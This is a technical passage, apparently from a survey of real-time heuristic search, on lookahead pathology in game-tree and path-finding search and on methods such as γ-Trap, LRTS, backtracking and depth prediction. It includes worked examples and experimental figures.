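Luštrek also doubted that the error rate should stay the same at every depth. In *Pathology in heuristic search* (2008), he notes that each move changes the value of a position only by a limited amount. Positions close to a balanced one are therefore also nearly balanced, while positions further down may be clearly won or lost, and noise seldom makes a clear win look like a loss. His model with real-numbered values and random noise has no pathology, even though its neighbouring positions are independent. By the arithmetic above, if the error rate were 10% one move ahead but 5% two moves ahead, a depth-2 search would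 find the winning move 92.75% of the time, against 90% at depth 1. The two depths would do equally well if the error rate two moves ahead were about 7%.

Even when deeper search helps overall, it can give worse decisions in individual positions, as the 2010 study found in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions it examined. In the African board game Kalah, deeper search gave worse decisions throughout when the number of moves per position was high enough. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game in which both players can win must contain positions where deeper search hurts. With two moves available, one step of search raises a 10% error to 19% if both moves lose, but cuts it to 1% if both win.

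Their algorithm uses this difference. It carries an estimated error rate up the tree with each value, and it uses a position's direct evaluation wherever that has a lower error rate than the searched value. For example, a two-move search might have 10% error at the frontier. One of the player's moves leads to a position where both replies look like wins for the player, so its searched value has an error rate of 19%, and the algorithm keeps the direct evaluation at 10%. The other move's searched value has an error rate of 9%, so the algorithm keeps it. The error at the top is then 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%, compared with 17.3% for ordinary minimax. On Pearl's game the algorithm made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at depth 7, and it beat minimax at every depth tested in a simplified Kalah. But it saves no time, because it searches below a position before discarding the result. It also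 can't use alpha-beta pruning, the standard method for skipping irrelevant branches.

Pathology is consistent with the theory of the value of computation. In that theory, a computation never lowers the expected payoff before its cost is subtracted, because the agent is assumed to revise its estimates correctly after each result. Minimax instead treats noisy estimates as exact, and taking the highest or lowest of several tends to select those with the largest errors in that direction. Treating the estimates as probabilities should help, but doing so roughly may not be enough. Zuckerman and colleagues also tested the product rule, which multiplies winning probabilities up the tree, and it still got worse with depth on Pearl's game.

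Hidden information and chance add another kind of error. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), about a program that plays Pokémon, attributes pathology to the guesses the program must make every turn about the opponent's choices, the opponent's hidden properties and the random numbers. The paper gives no figures for the effect.

### The same effect without an opponent

*Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) showed that pathology can occur even when a single agent looks for a low-cost path, where it only takes minima and its heuristic is often admissible and consistent. A small example shows why. Suppose every move costs 1 and the agent stands between two corridors. The states along the left corridor have heuristic values 3, 4 and 3, and those along the right have 4, 3 and 4. The agent's own state has heuristic value 4.

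| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total cost, d = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Estimated total cost, d = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Estimated total cost, d = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| True total cost | 6 | 8 |

The agent correctly goes left at depth 1, wrongly goes right at depth 2, and goes left again at depth 3, even though no estimate gets less accurate as the search deepens. At depth 2 the agent has found everything bad about going left but not yet everything bad about going right, so the worse corridor looks better.

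### How common it is in pathfinding

The main measurement comes from *Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2008), which generated 1,000 problems on five maps from a commercial role-playing game. The maps had 2,765 to 16,142 open cells, and the problems had shortest-path costs between 90 and 100. The agent used Learning Real-Time Search (LRTS), which resembles LRTA* except that the agent follows its chosen path for all d moves, where d is the search depth, before it searches again. The agent solved every problem at each depth from 1 to 10.

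Luštrek and Bulitko counted a problem as pathological if any of the nine increases in search depth made the path longer, and 92.8% of the problems were pathological. They also solved every problem exactly, so they could measure the share of the agent's moves that did not lie on a shortest path. This share rose with at least one increase in depth in 93.7% of the problems.

The test is strict, because even a tiny rise in path length anywhere between depth 1 and depth 10 counts as pathology. If path length varied at random with depth, almost every problem would fail, with 4.5 rises on average. The typical problem had two or three, so most increases in depth did not lengthen the path. Luštrek calls the pathology in pathfinding "common, but not very strong".

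*Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2006) had earlier tested whether small rises in error accounted for the number of pathological problems. Of its 1,000 problems, which were generally shorter, 61.5% were pathological along the agent's own path. Ignoring error rises of 9% or less lowered this only to 57.7%. In randomly chosen states, the same change cut the figure from 42.2% to 4.3%, so nearly all of the apparent pathology in those states was noise.

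That study also gives the average path lengths, which matter more to a designer than the number of rises.

| Fixed depth | Average path length | States generated per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 226.4 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

Depth 1 gave the shortest paths and used about a nineteenth as much search per move as depth 10. Picking the best depth for each problem would have cut the average path length to 107.9, and no single depth came close to that. Bulitko and Lee's LRTA* agents did travel less the deeper they searched, but they searched again after every move, and their totals covered repeated trips.

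### What causes it in pathfinding

The maps themselves do not cause the pathology. When Luštrek and Bulitko placed the agent in every state of a map in turn, without learned values, it chose correctly at one depth and wrongly at the next in only 3.9% of the states. This is not quite comparable with the figure for a problem, which averages over all the states the agent visits, a mean of 485. Testing 485 random states per problem raised the share of pathological problems to 16.9%, still far below 93.7%. The agent tends to visit slightly worse states than average, but testing the states it had visited gave only 23.2%.

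To find what else differs along the agent's path, Luštrek and Bulitko changed one part of the algorithm or the measurement at a time.

| Experiment on the agent's own path | Pathological by path length | Pathological by share of wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LRTS | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Wrong moves counted without learned values | not measured | 70.4% |
| All states in the searched area updated | 93.4% | 93.3% |
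| New search after every move | 39.8% | 34.7% |
| Heuristic that overestimates | 86.2% | 86.1% |

Learned values are one reason deeper search can give worse decisions. As the agent moves, it raises stored values that were too low, and a shallow search gains more from these corrections. On an empty map, a search of depth d covers (2d + 1)² cells and only one has an updated value, which is one cell in 9 at depth 1 and one in 441 at depth 10. Shallow agents also return to the same places more often. To remove this advantage from the measurement, Luštrek and Bulitko had the agent move using its learned values, but in every state they judged the move it would have made with the original heuristic. Pathology fell from 93.7% to 70.4%.

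In their second test of this idea, they updated every state in the searched area, expecting this to put all depths on an equal footing, but pathology stayed at about 93%. At depths above 1, the agent now reached the goal by paths 2.5 to 4.3 times shorter. It therefore returned less often to states with updated values, and the benefit of learning fell even more steeply with depth. They concede that this explanation may be partly wrong, although the measured volume of updates is consistent with it. A later section covers the more general tradeoff between depth and learning.

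Searching after every move reduced pathology the most, to 34.7% of problems, and made paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1. An agent that searches to depth 10 and then makes ten moves bases ten decisions on one search, so its advantage over a shallow agent is smaller than the depths suggest. It also commits to moves that a later search might have corrected. At depth 10, searching after every move generated 10.8 times as many states per move, though the shorter paths offset part of the extra computation. Luštrek and Bulitko suggest a compromise in which the agent decides when it needs a new search. LRTA* is very similar to the version that searches after every move, so it may also be pathological on some problems.

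An admissible heuristic also contributes. The agent heads for the frontier state with the lowest estimated total, and if all estimates are too low or exact, the lowest is likely to be one of the least accurate. A deeper search examines more states, so it is more likely to find such an estimate. Luštrek and Bulitko reversed the errors, so that a heuristic value 5 below the true cost became 5 above it. This lowered pathology only to about 86%, and problems with four or more rises became more common, going from 18.0% to 54.8% by path length. But the agent's paths were nearly optimal and 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than before, so the rises may often have been small. Reversing the errors also requires the true costs, which a real agent doesn't have.

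### Monte Carlo tree search

Many modern game programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of searching to a uniform depth. It adds one position to the tree at a time, estimates that position's value, and updates the average value of every position on the way to it. The commonest version, UCT, chooses which branch to follow by the score

$$\bar{Q}(s') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s')}}$$

where s is the current position, s' is the position after the move, Q̄ is its average value so far, n counts visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely visited. UCT finds the best move in the long run, but nothing guarantees that its choice improves steadily along the way.

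Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested UCT on artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the probability that each alternative to a correct move turns a won position into a lost one. They proved that at a rate of 1, where every alternative loses, UCT is pathological if its exploration constant c is large enough, even when it evaluates every position perfectly. The proof requires c to be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N positions, or about 330 for 100 positions. With so much weight on exploration, UCT visits all branches almost evenly.

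Spreading visits evenly causes trouble because UCT averages the results. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of wins for the player is 100% directly after the winning move and 0% directly after the losing move. One level further down, the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%, then 37.5% and 31.25%. The gap halves with each level while the number of positions doubles, so the two averages get closer as the tree grows, until UCT can't tell the moves apart.

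In the experiments, pathology appeared at much lower values of c than the proof requires. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, each 50 moves deep, and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations, with position estimates that imitated those of the chess engine Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made decisions worse at every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and c was high, and at 0.5 the effect almost vanished. Minimax was pathological in the same games from a critical rate of about 0.7, even though its evaluation had many distinct values, so fine-grained evaluation does not always prevent pathology.

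They found few signs of pathology when they ran UCT on Pearl's game, and did not test whether it occurs in full-scale games. They did estimate critical rates in chess, and 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9, so the condition is not unusual. Haque (2021) also found individual cases of pathology in chess endgames, where the neural network of the program Leela Chess Zero picks the correct move without any search, but every search Haque tried picks a wrong one.

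### The deepest search as a yardstick

Judging which search depth was right for a state requires knowing which actions are optimal there. Luštrek and Bulitko could work this out because their maps were small enough to solve. On larger problems, researchers can instead treat the deepest feasible search as correct, and some methods for predicting depth train a classifier on labels made this way. Because of pathology, some of those labels are wrong, and how many depends on the domain. The assumption is fairly safe in chess, which also supports using a depth-15 engine search as the standard in the study of online players. But for the LRTS agents on game maps in the 2006 study, the deepest setting gave longer paths on average than the shallowest. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring decision quality at a range of search budgets in one's own domain before relying on more search.

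## Searching deeper until progress is possible

An agent can't tell beforehand where a fixed search depth will be too shallow, but it can notice when it is stuck. In state D of the eight-state example, the stored value is 1, yet the only way forward leads to a state with value 2. In the earliest adaptive methods for real-time search, the agent searches very little while the values along its path keep falling, and searches deeper when they stop falling.

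### Heuristic depressions and Ishida's remedy

Toru Ishida described heuristic depressions in 1992, and Hernández and Baier (2014) restate his construction in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*. The region starts as a single state whose heuristic value is no higher than its neighbours' values. It grows by adding bordering states, as long as no state in the region has a higher value than any state on its border. In the eight-state example, the region starts at D (value 1) and takes in C (2) and B (3). It can't take in A (4), because A's other neighbour, E, has a value of only 3.

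LRTA* with d = 1 leaves such a region only after its updates have filled it in. Hernández and Baier point out that, in the worst case, this requires raising every value in the region several times.

Ishida's definition doesn't account for the cost of leaving the depression. A state may have a higher value than a bordering state and still trap the agent, if the difference is smaller than the cost of reaching that bordering state. Hernández and Baier therefore define a cost-sensitive depression as a connected region where every state's value is lower than the cost of reaching any bordering state plus that bordering state's value. In one of their grid examples, widening the grid leaves Ishida's depression the same size but enlarges the cost-sensitive one, and LRTA* visits every cell of the larger region two or three times before it escapes. On the eight-state map, both definitions pick out D,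 C and B.

In Ishida's remedy, as Bulitko and colleagues describe it, the agent behaves like LRTA* until it detects a depression, then switches to a limited A* search and uses the results to correct the whole depression at once. From D, a search that covered D, C and B and read A's value of 4 could store 7, 6 and 5 for those three states respectively, and the agent would walk straight out. Bulitko and colleagues object that a designer has to tune by hand the parameters that control the switch, and that correcting every value in the depression takes extra time.

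### The γ-Trap algorithm

A more gradual method came in 2004, when Bulitko, in *Learning for Adaptive Real-time Search*, proposed an algorithm called γ-Trap. It deepens the search one step at a time and stops as soon as it finds progress. The γ in the name is a weight on distance between 0 and 1, written w in the formulas below, and has nothing to do with discounting. The user sets w and a maximum depth, d_max. In its current state s, the agent does the following:

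1. Set d to 1.
2. Generate the states exactly d actions away. For each such state s′, compute w × dist(s, s′) + h(s′), where dist is the cost of the cheapest path from s to s′.
3. If the lowest of these sums is no higher than h(s), walk all the way to that state without changing any stored value, and start again from there.
4. Otherwise raise d by one and return to step 2, unless d has reached d_max.
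5. If no depth up to d_max qualifies, s is a "γ-trap". Raise h(s) to the highest of the d_max lowest sums and step back to the state of the previous search. At the start of the trip there is no such state, so the agent stays where it is and searches again.

The condition in step 3 is equivalent to h(s) − h(s′) ≥ w × dist(s, s′), so the agent's estimated distance to the goal must fall by at least w per unit of distance traveled. With w = 1 it must fall by a full unit, and with w = 0.2 a fifth of that is enough. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, with w setting the aspiration level.

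Step 5 keeps the heuristic admissible. The best route from s to the goal must cross the ring of states exactly one action away, then the ring two actions away, and so on. The state where it crosses a ring has a sum no higher than the true cost of the route, so each ring's lowest sum is a lower bound on that cost. The agent stores the highest of these bounds. The bound holds only for rings no farther away than the goal, a restriction Bulitko and Lee later added to the algorithm.

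Bulitko's theorem covers problems with finitely many states, reversible actions, a reachable goal and an admissible initial heuristic. The agent reaches the goal on every trip, and after a finite number of trips it settles on a path whose cost is at most h*(s₀)/w, where s₀ is the start state. With w = 0.2, that is at most five times the optimal cost.

Bulitko and Lee give the argument for a closely related algorithm. Updates raise values, and no value can rise above the true cost, so the updates eventually stop. After that, the stored value falls with every walk, so the agent can't return to a state it has left and must end at the goal. Along the way, the value starts at no more than h*(s₀), falls by at least w per unit of cost, and ends at 0, which gives the bound. The 2004 formula also divides by the smallest action cost. If every action cost 2 and w were 1, that would limit the final path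 to half the optimal cost, which is impossible, so the later version without that division is correct.

### γ-Trap on the eight-state map

The table shows the agent's path from D to G with d_max = 3 and w = 1. Each sum is the lowest at a depth the agent searched.

| Search | State | Stored value | Lowest sums at depths 1, 2, 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 1 | 3, 5, 7 | store 7, stay |
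| 2 | D | 7 | 3 | walk to C |
| 3 | C | 2 | 4, 6, 6 | store 6, back to D |
| 4 | D | 7 | 7 | walk to C |
| 5 | C | 6 | 4 | walk to B |
| 6 | B | 3 | 5, 5, 5 | store 5, back to C |
| 7 | C | 6 | 6 | walk to B |
| 8 | B | 5 | 5 | walk to A |
| 9–12 | A, E, F, I | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 (depth 1 only) | one step each, to G |

The agent makes 11 moves, three updates and 21 expansions. It never walks more than one step per search because, whenever w = 1 and the heuristic is consistent, if a state several steps away satisfies the condition in step 3, the first state on the way there does too. So if depth 1 fails, every greater depth fails as well, until updates have made the stored values inconsistent. With w = 1, deeper search mostly makes the updates larger.

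With w = 0.2 a deeper search can find a way out.

| Search | State | Stored value | Lowest sums at depths 1, 2, 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 1 | 2.2, 3.4, 4.6 | store 4.6, stay |
| 2 | D | 4.6 | 2.2 | walk to C |
| 3 | C | 2 | 3.2, 4.4, 3.6 | store 4.4, back to D |
| 4 | D | 4.6 | 4.6 | walk to C |
| 5 | C | 4.4 | 3.2 | walk to B |
| 6 | B | 3 | 4.2, 3.4, 2.6 | walk to F through A and E |
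| 7 | F | 2 | 1.2 | walk to I |
| 8 | I | 1 | 0.2 | walk to G |

This takes nine moves, two updates and 17 expansions. From B, the agent finds F three steps away with a value one lower than B's, which is enough progress at w = 0.2.

Other settings give quite different results on the same map.

| Method | Moves | Expansions | Updates that raise a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRTA*, d = 1 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
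| LRTA*, d = 2 | 7 | 19 | 3 |
| γ-Trap, d_max = 1, w = 1 | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| γ-Trap, d_max = 1, w = 0.2 | 25 | 32 | 16 |
| γ-Trap, d_max = 3, w = 1 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| γ-Trap, d_max = 3, w = 0.2 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| γ-Trap, d_max = 5, w = 0.2 | 7 | 13 | 1 |

A low weight without deeper search is the worst choice in the table, because each update raises a value only slightly. With d_max = 5, the agent gets from C to I in a single walk, takes the shortest path, and uses six fewer expansions than LRTA* at depth 2. But a designer would need to know the map to pick 5, and that setting still uses four more expansions than searching two steps ahead only in C.

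The rule also has a weakness that no setting of w or d_max removes. Suppose the agent starts at A, four moves from G. B and E both have a value of 3, so both qualify at depth 1 and the agent picks one at random. If it picks B, the estimates keep falling through C to D, so the agent doesn't search beyond depth 1 until it reaches the end of the dead-end corridor. With d_max = 3 and w = 1, it then backs out one state at a time and reaches G after 10 moves. LRTA* with d = 4 would have found G from A. γ-Trap searches deeper once the agent is stuck, but the decision that led to the detour was at A, where the estimates looked fine.

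### The sliding-tile experiments

Bulitko tested γ-Trap on ten sets of 100 random 8-puzzles. The agent solved each puzzle repeatedly until no stored value changed, and the convergence cost is the total cost of all its moves in the process. Bulitko compared γ-Trap mainly with weighted LRTA*, by Masashi Shimbo and Toru Ishida, which is LRTA* with its initial heuristic multiplied by a factor above 1. Another comparison was with FALCONS, by David Furcy and Sven Koenig, which also learns distances from the start state.

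γ-Trap's convergence cost was about seven times lower than that of the best weighted LRTA*, 13 times lower than that of FALCONS and 31 times lower than that of LRTA*. Its final paths cost 144% of the optimum, against 120% for the best weighted LRTA*. That is far better than the 500% that the theorem allows at w = 0.2. On 100 harder 15-puzzles, with room for four million stored values, γ-Trap was the only algorithm that converged on all of them. Its final paths there averaged 110% of the optimum, against 520% for the most successful weighted LRTA*. Path costs also swung less from one trip to the next. In exchange, the agent's first trip was more expensive.

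All of these figures come from runs with a maximum depth of one, so the agent has no depth to adapt. It either moves to a neighbour or updates and steps back. With w = 1, this is SLA* (Search and Learning A*), which Li-Yen Shue and Reza Zamani published in 1993, so the figures measure SLA* with a distance weight.

Bulitko also ran a version that moves forward after an update instead of stepping back. It performed much like weighted LRTA* in learning speed and on its first trip, so he concluded that backtracking was the main cause of both the fast learning and the long first trips. He reports the same trend at depths of 2, 5, 10 and 15 but gives no numbers for them. He measured moves, but stopping a search early is supposed to reduce expansions. Testing adaptive depth would also require comparing γ-Trap with a version that always searches to d_max, which the paper doesn't do. Its results are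 good evidence for backtracking on sliding tiles but provide almost no evidence about choosing the depth in each state.

### Why stepping back speeds up learning

Bulitko and Lee illustrate the effect of backtracking with five states in a row, with the goal at one end and the agent starting at the other. From goal to start, the true costs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the heuristic values are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. LRTA* raises one value on each trip, starting with the middle state, so it needs three trips and 12 moves to correct them all. SLA* walks two steps to the middle state and corrects it, steps back to correct the next state, steps back again to correct the start state, and then walks to the goal. Its first trip takes eight moves instead of LRTA*'s four, but it corrects all the values.

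An agent that steps back after every update provably does all its learning on the first trip. If it breaks ties the same way each time, its second trip already follows its final route. An agent that makes only one trip therefore spends effort on learning it will never use.

### LRTS turns the depth back into a setting

Bulitko and Lee's Learning Real-Time Search (LRTS), the algorithm used for most of the pathology measurements on game maps, combines the ideas in γ-Trap with those of competing algorithms. Its three settings are the depth d, the distance weight w, and a learning quota T. T is the total amount the agent may raise its values on one trip before it has to step back after each further raise. With T = 0 the agent steps back after every raise, and with an infinite T it never does. LRTA*, weighted LRTA* and SLA* are special cases with d = 1.

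Bulitko and Lee also prove that LRTS with T = 0 is equivalent to γ-Trap. However, the γ-Trap in their proof always searches to the full depth d and walks d moves, without the early stop that made the depth adaptive in the 2004 version. On the eight-state map, the fixed version does better than the adaptive one at the same maximum depth. With d = 3 and w = 1, the fixed-depth agent stores 7 in D, walks three moves to A, three more to I, and then one to G, for a total of seven moves and 14 expansions. The adaptive rule takes 11 moves and 21 expansions, since it stopped at C after its first update and was trapped there again.

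Bulitko and Lee separated the settings, which let them test backtracking in several domains. All results in this table use d = 1 and w = 1. In the sensor network, 800 simulated nodes pass messages from neighbour to neighbour until the messages reach a destination, and the cost is the number of hops.

| Domain | First trip, T = 0 | First trip, T infinite | All trips, T = 0 | All trips, T infinite |
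|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | 1,846 | 371 | 2,321 | 58,002 |
| Game maps, small | 434 | 235 | 457 | 935 |
| Game maps, large | not given | not given | 9,741 | 9,346 |
| Sensor network | 6,117 | 549 | 6,138 | 8,188 |

Stepping back cuts the total cost 25-fold in the 8-puzzle and roughly halves it on small maps, but slightly increases it on large maps. Bulitko and Lee call the reason an open question. Stepping back still saves memory on large maps, storing 174 values instead of 303. The big gain from 2004 thus depends on the domain, and it disappears in pathfinding on large maps, the standard application of real-time search.

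The distance weight works better. On the large maps, w = 0.3 lowered total travel from 9,346 to 1,908, and the final paths were only 2.2% longer than optimal. At w = 0.1, travel rose to 2,832 because a heavily scaled heuristic gives less useful guidance.

Bulitko and Lee then tried 1,000 combinations of the three settings on 1,000 pathfinding problems. Depth 10, w = 0.3 and no backtracking gave the least travel. When they counted planning as well as travel, the best depth was 1 at planning speeds below about 186 states per unit of travel and 10 above that, the smallest and largest depths they tested. On the 15-puzzles with four million stored values and T = 0, final paths were 4% worse than optimal at depth 4 and 10% worse at depth 2. Bulitko and Lee described choosing the settings for a new domain as trial and error.

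### How bad backtracking can get

Because experimental results differed from one domain to the next, Bulitko and Bulitko (2009), in *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search*, looked for bounds that hold for any search problem. For a broad family of algorithms, they measure the cost of the path the agent has built when it reaches the goal, leaving out the moves it took back. In the worst case, this cost grows exponentially with the learning quota T. In one family of problems, a quota of 12m leads to a path of cost 9 × 2^(m+1) − 5, so a quota of 12 gives a cost of 31 and a quota of 120 gives 18,427. The paper states its theorems without proofs.

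The exponential growth occurs only when the path visits the same states repeatedly. If no state repeats, the path's cost grows only in proportion to T. An agent can ensure this by deleting loops from its record of the path, but the deletion may take longer as the path grows, and the time per move is fixed. Bulitko and Bulitko also suggest dividing the path into segments and letting the agent step back only within the current one. This keeps the cost below three times the optimum plus 2T when the initial heuristic is admissible.

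Their framework also allows adaptive depth again. One example is an agent that widens its search until its current state is no longer a trap, or until it reaches a maximum depth, and then updates every state it has searched. They note that this agent falls outside LRTS, which can't vary its depth. They did not test the agent, but their completeness theorem covers it, so it reaches the goal on any finite problem.

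### Steering out of a depression instead of searching out

Hernández and Baier keep the amount of search per step fixed and respond to a depression by changing where the agent goes. They prove that any state whose value has risen above its initial value was in a cost-sensitive depression, so their agents mark every such state. In mark-and-avoid, the agent heads for the best unmarked state on the frontier, or makes the usual choice if all of them are marked. In move-to-border, the agent picks the frontier state whose value has risen least, because it is probably nearest the edge of the depression.

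Adding these rules to LSS-LRTA* and Real-Time Adaptive A* gives four new algorithms, which were tested on game maps and mazes that the agent doesn't know beforehand. When the agent has little time to search, the move-to-border versions find paths up to ten times shorter than the originals. All four still reach the goal and eventually settle on an optimal path.

Part of that advantage comes from how badly very small searches do on these maps. Real-Time Adaptive A* with one expansion per search had an average path cost of 1,146,014, over 500 problems on each of 12 game maps. With 256 expansions, the average fell to 13,962. Total planning time also fell, from 448 to 126 milliseconds per problem, because the agent searched far fewer times. The LRTS agents in Luštrek and Bulitko's 2006 study did not improve nearly as much with depth. One likely reason is that Real-Time Adaptive A* updates every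 state it expands. Doing the same also shortened the LRTS agents' paths at depths above 1.

On the eight-state map, mark-and-avoid reaches G in seven moves and seven expansions, with one expansion per search. The agent raises D's value, marks D and moves to C, where it finds D marked and B unmarked, so the tie that sent LRTA* back to D no longer matters. The map favours the method because the corridor has only one way out. An agent that starts at A and breaks the tie towards B still walks to the end of the corridor and back, for 10 moves in all, because it marks no state until it reaches D.

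## Predicting the depth in advance from features or stored tables

γ-Trap searches deeper only once progress stops, which is too late for an agent that starts at A in the eight-state example. A designer can instead work out in advance how deep the agent needs to search in each state, and either store these depths or train a program to predict them. Bulitko and colleagues tried both in their 2008 study.

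### Optimal search depth

The optimal search depth of a state is the shallowest depth at which the agent picks an optimal action, one that starts a lowest-cost path to the goal. It depends on the goal as well as the state. A designer can find it by computing the true costs and running LRTA* searches from the state at depths 1, 2, 3 and so on until one picks an optimal action. The table shows the optimal depths for the eight-state example with its initial heuristic values. A tie between a right and a wrong move counts as a failure.

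| State | D | C | B | A | E | F | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic error, h* − h | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal search depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expansions at that depth | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A state needs a deep search when errors in the estimates of other states make a wrong move look as good as the right one. A needs the deepest search on the map even though its own estimate is exact. Up to depth 3, the sums along the dead-end corridor equal those along the real route. They differ only at depth 4, where the corridor has no more steps and the real route reaches G. D's estimate has the largest error, but the agent has only one move there, so depth 1 is enough.

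An agent that starts at D and uses these depths takes seven moves and 19 expansions. That is no better than searching two steps ahead everywhere, whereas searching two steps ahead only in C took nine expansions. The table's depths are too large for this trip because they are based on the initial values, and the search in C raises C's value. An agent that starts at A has no raised values to use. With a depth of 4 in A and 1 afterwards, it reaches G in four moves and 10 expansions.

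### Why estimates get better near the goal

A heuristic usually ignores some of the problem's constraints. Straight-line distance ignores walls, and the standard estimate for sliding-tile puzzles would be exact if tiles could pass through each other. The closer a state is to the goal, the fewer constraints are likely to lie in between, so the estimate tends to be more accurate. The eight-state map fits this pattern if "close" refers to the true distance, but the agent knows only the estimated distance, which is 1 for both D and I.

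On a map from *Baldur's Gate*, Bulitko and colleagues found that depth 1 is optimal in many areas, but others need much deeper searches. In 2006, Luštrek and Bulitko had measured how much an agent could gain by adapting its depth to such differences, using one goal on a map with 8,743 states. They defined the best depth slightly differently, as the depth from 1 to 10 that gives the shortest whole path from a state.

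| How the agent gets its depth | Average path length | States generated per move |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed depth, which is 1 | 253.2 | 7.8 |
| Best depth for the start state, kept for the whole trip | 132.4 | 59.3 |
| Best depth for each state, looked up along the way | 113.3 | 34.0 |
| The same, with one depth for each of 296 regions | 133.4 | 40.9 |
| The same, with 58 regions | 169.3 | 50.5 |
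| The same, with 12 regions | 235.7 | 55.5 |

Looking up the depth as it moved more than halved the agent's path length, although the agent did more than four times as much search per move. Most of the gain remained when whole regions shared one depth. But the test used only one map and one goal. The agents also used LRTS, which, unlike LRTA*, makes d moves per search, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the harm this causes.

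### Predicting the depth with a decision tree

The 2008 study predicts the search depth from 11 features using a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions about those features. Four describe the agent's recent history: its estimated distance to the goal, how far it has come in the last n steps, how many different states it has visited in that time, and how much it has raised their values. An agent that has barely moved and has raised many values is probably in a heuristic depression, where a deeper search usually helps.

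The other seven features come from a quick search one or two steps deep. They include the number of frontier states it finds relative to an empty map, which indicates how many obstacles are nearby, and the share of those states with raised values. If the quick search picks the same action as on the agent's last visit to the state, the values there may already be consistent with one another, so a shallow search may be enough.

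Training the tree requires example states labelled with the right depth. Computing optimal actions for all of them would be slow, so Bulitko and colleagues assumed that the deepest search picks the right action. For each state, they searched to a maximum depth d_max, then to shallower and shallower depths until the chosen action changed. The label is the shallowest depth reached before that change, so every depth from the label up to d_max gives the same action.

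This assumption can be false because of lookahead pathology or because d_max is too small. In state B of the eight-state example, searches of depth 1 and 2 both wrongly choose to move towards C, so with d_max = 2 the label would be 1, although the optimal depth is 3. At best, an agent using the tree makes the same choices as the d_max agent with less search.

*Dynamic Control in Path-Planning with Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Bulitko, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the work, used only four history features. Its tree predicted the label correctly 72% of the time with d_max = 5, but 44% of the time with d_max = 20. A wrong prediction is not always harmful. If it is too deep, the agent wastes some expansions, and if it is too shallow, the agent may still pick the right action.

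### Storing depths in a table

The alternative is to compute the optimal depths for a particular map and look them up. A map of 512 × 512 cells has about 11 billion pairs of start and goal cells, too many to compute or store. Bulitko and colleagues therefore stored one depth for each pair of regions:

1. Merge groups of cells that are all neighbours of one another into single units, then merge those units in the same way, and so on. Each round cuts the number of units by a factor of two to four. After five rounds, a region has about 100 cells.
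2. For each pair of regions, take the cell nearest the middle of one as the start and the cell nearest the middle of the other as the goal.
3. Compute the true distances to that goal and, from them, the optimal action at the start.
4. Run LRTA* searches at increasing depths until one picks an optimal action or the depth reaches a cap, c.
5. Store that depth for the pair.

Capping the depth keeps the search real-time, because the optimal depth can grow with the map. Before each move, the agent looks up the depth stored for its own region paired with the goal's region. With 100 cells per region, each stored depth applies to about 10,000 pairs of cells.

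When many cells share one table entry, the entry can usefully store a search depth, but not the optimal action or the true cost. Suppose the top corridor of the eight-state map is a single region with B as its representative. The shared action would be "left", which is impossible in A. A shared cost of 5 would make all four cells look equally far from the goal, so the agent could not tell which way to go. A shared depth of 3 wastes some search in D and leaves a tie in A, but the agent still searches from its actual position. LRTA* reaches the goal at any depth (with pathmax, if the heuristic is inconsistent), so a poorly chosen depth can lengthen the trip but cannot prevent arrival. For the same reason, stored depths are also more reliable than stored actions or costs when the map changes, for example when a bridge is destroyed in a game.

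The depth table doesn't rely on the assumption that deeper searches are better, since it uses true optimal actions. The decision tree uses almost no memory and can run on maps its designers never saw, such as player-made ones. The study gives little evidence of how well the tree works on unseen maps, because the training data came from all the maps in the test.

### Depth selection alone

Bulitko and colleagues tested the methods on 300 problems on three game maps, each at most 193 cells across. They excluded any setting that needed more than 1,000 expansions for a single move. For the same path quality, both the decision tree and the depth table needed a third to a half as many expansions as fixed-depth LRTA*. With about 100 expansions per move, the paths were about 50% longer than optimal. This was about as good as Koenig's version of LRTA*, which updates every state in its search area.

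On the same maps enlarged to 512 × 512 cells, every method that estimated distances to the final goal gave paths 300% to 1,700% longer than optimal. The decision tree was still clearly better than a fixed depth, but its paths were at least four times the optimal length. The depth table exceeded the limit of 1,000 expansions at every setting. With a cap of 80, for instance, its paths were only 36% longer than optimal, but the agent reached the cap in 11% of the states it visited and averaged 1,214 expansions per move. It needed such deep searches because the estimates were very inaccurate so far from the goal.

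The depth table sometimes did worse than a fixed depth, mainly with large regions and small caps. A depth of 1 may be right where the agent enters a region but far too shallow at the other end, where a moderate fixed depth would do better.

### Moving the goal closer

Distance estimates are better near the goal, so the agent can also improve them by heading for a nearer goal. For each pair of regions, Bulitko and colleagues stored a subgoal, the cell where an optimal path from the start enters the next region. The agent estimates distances to this subgoal until it reaches it, then looks up the next one.

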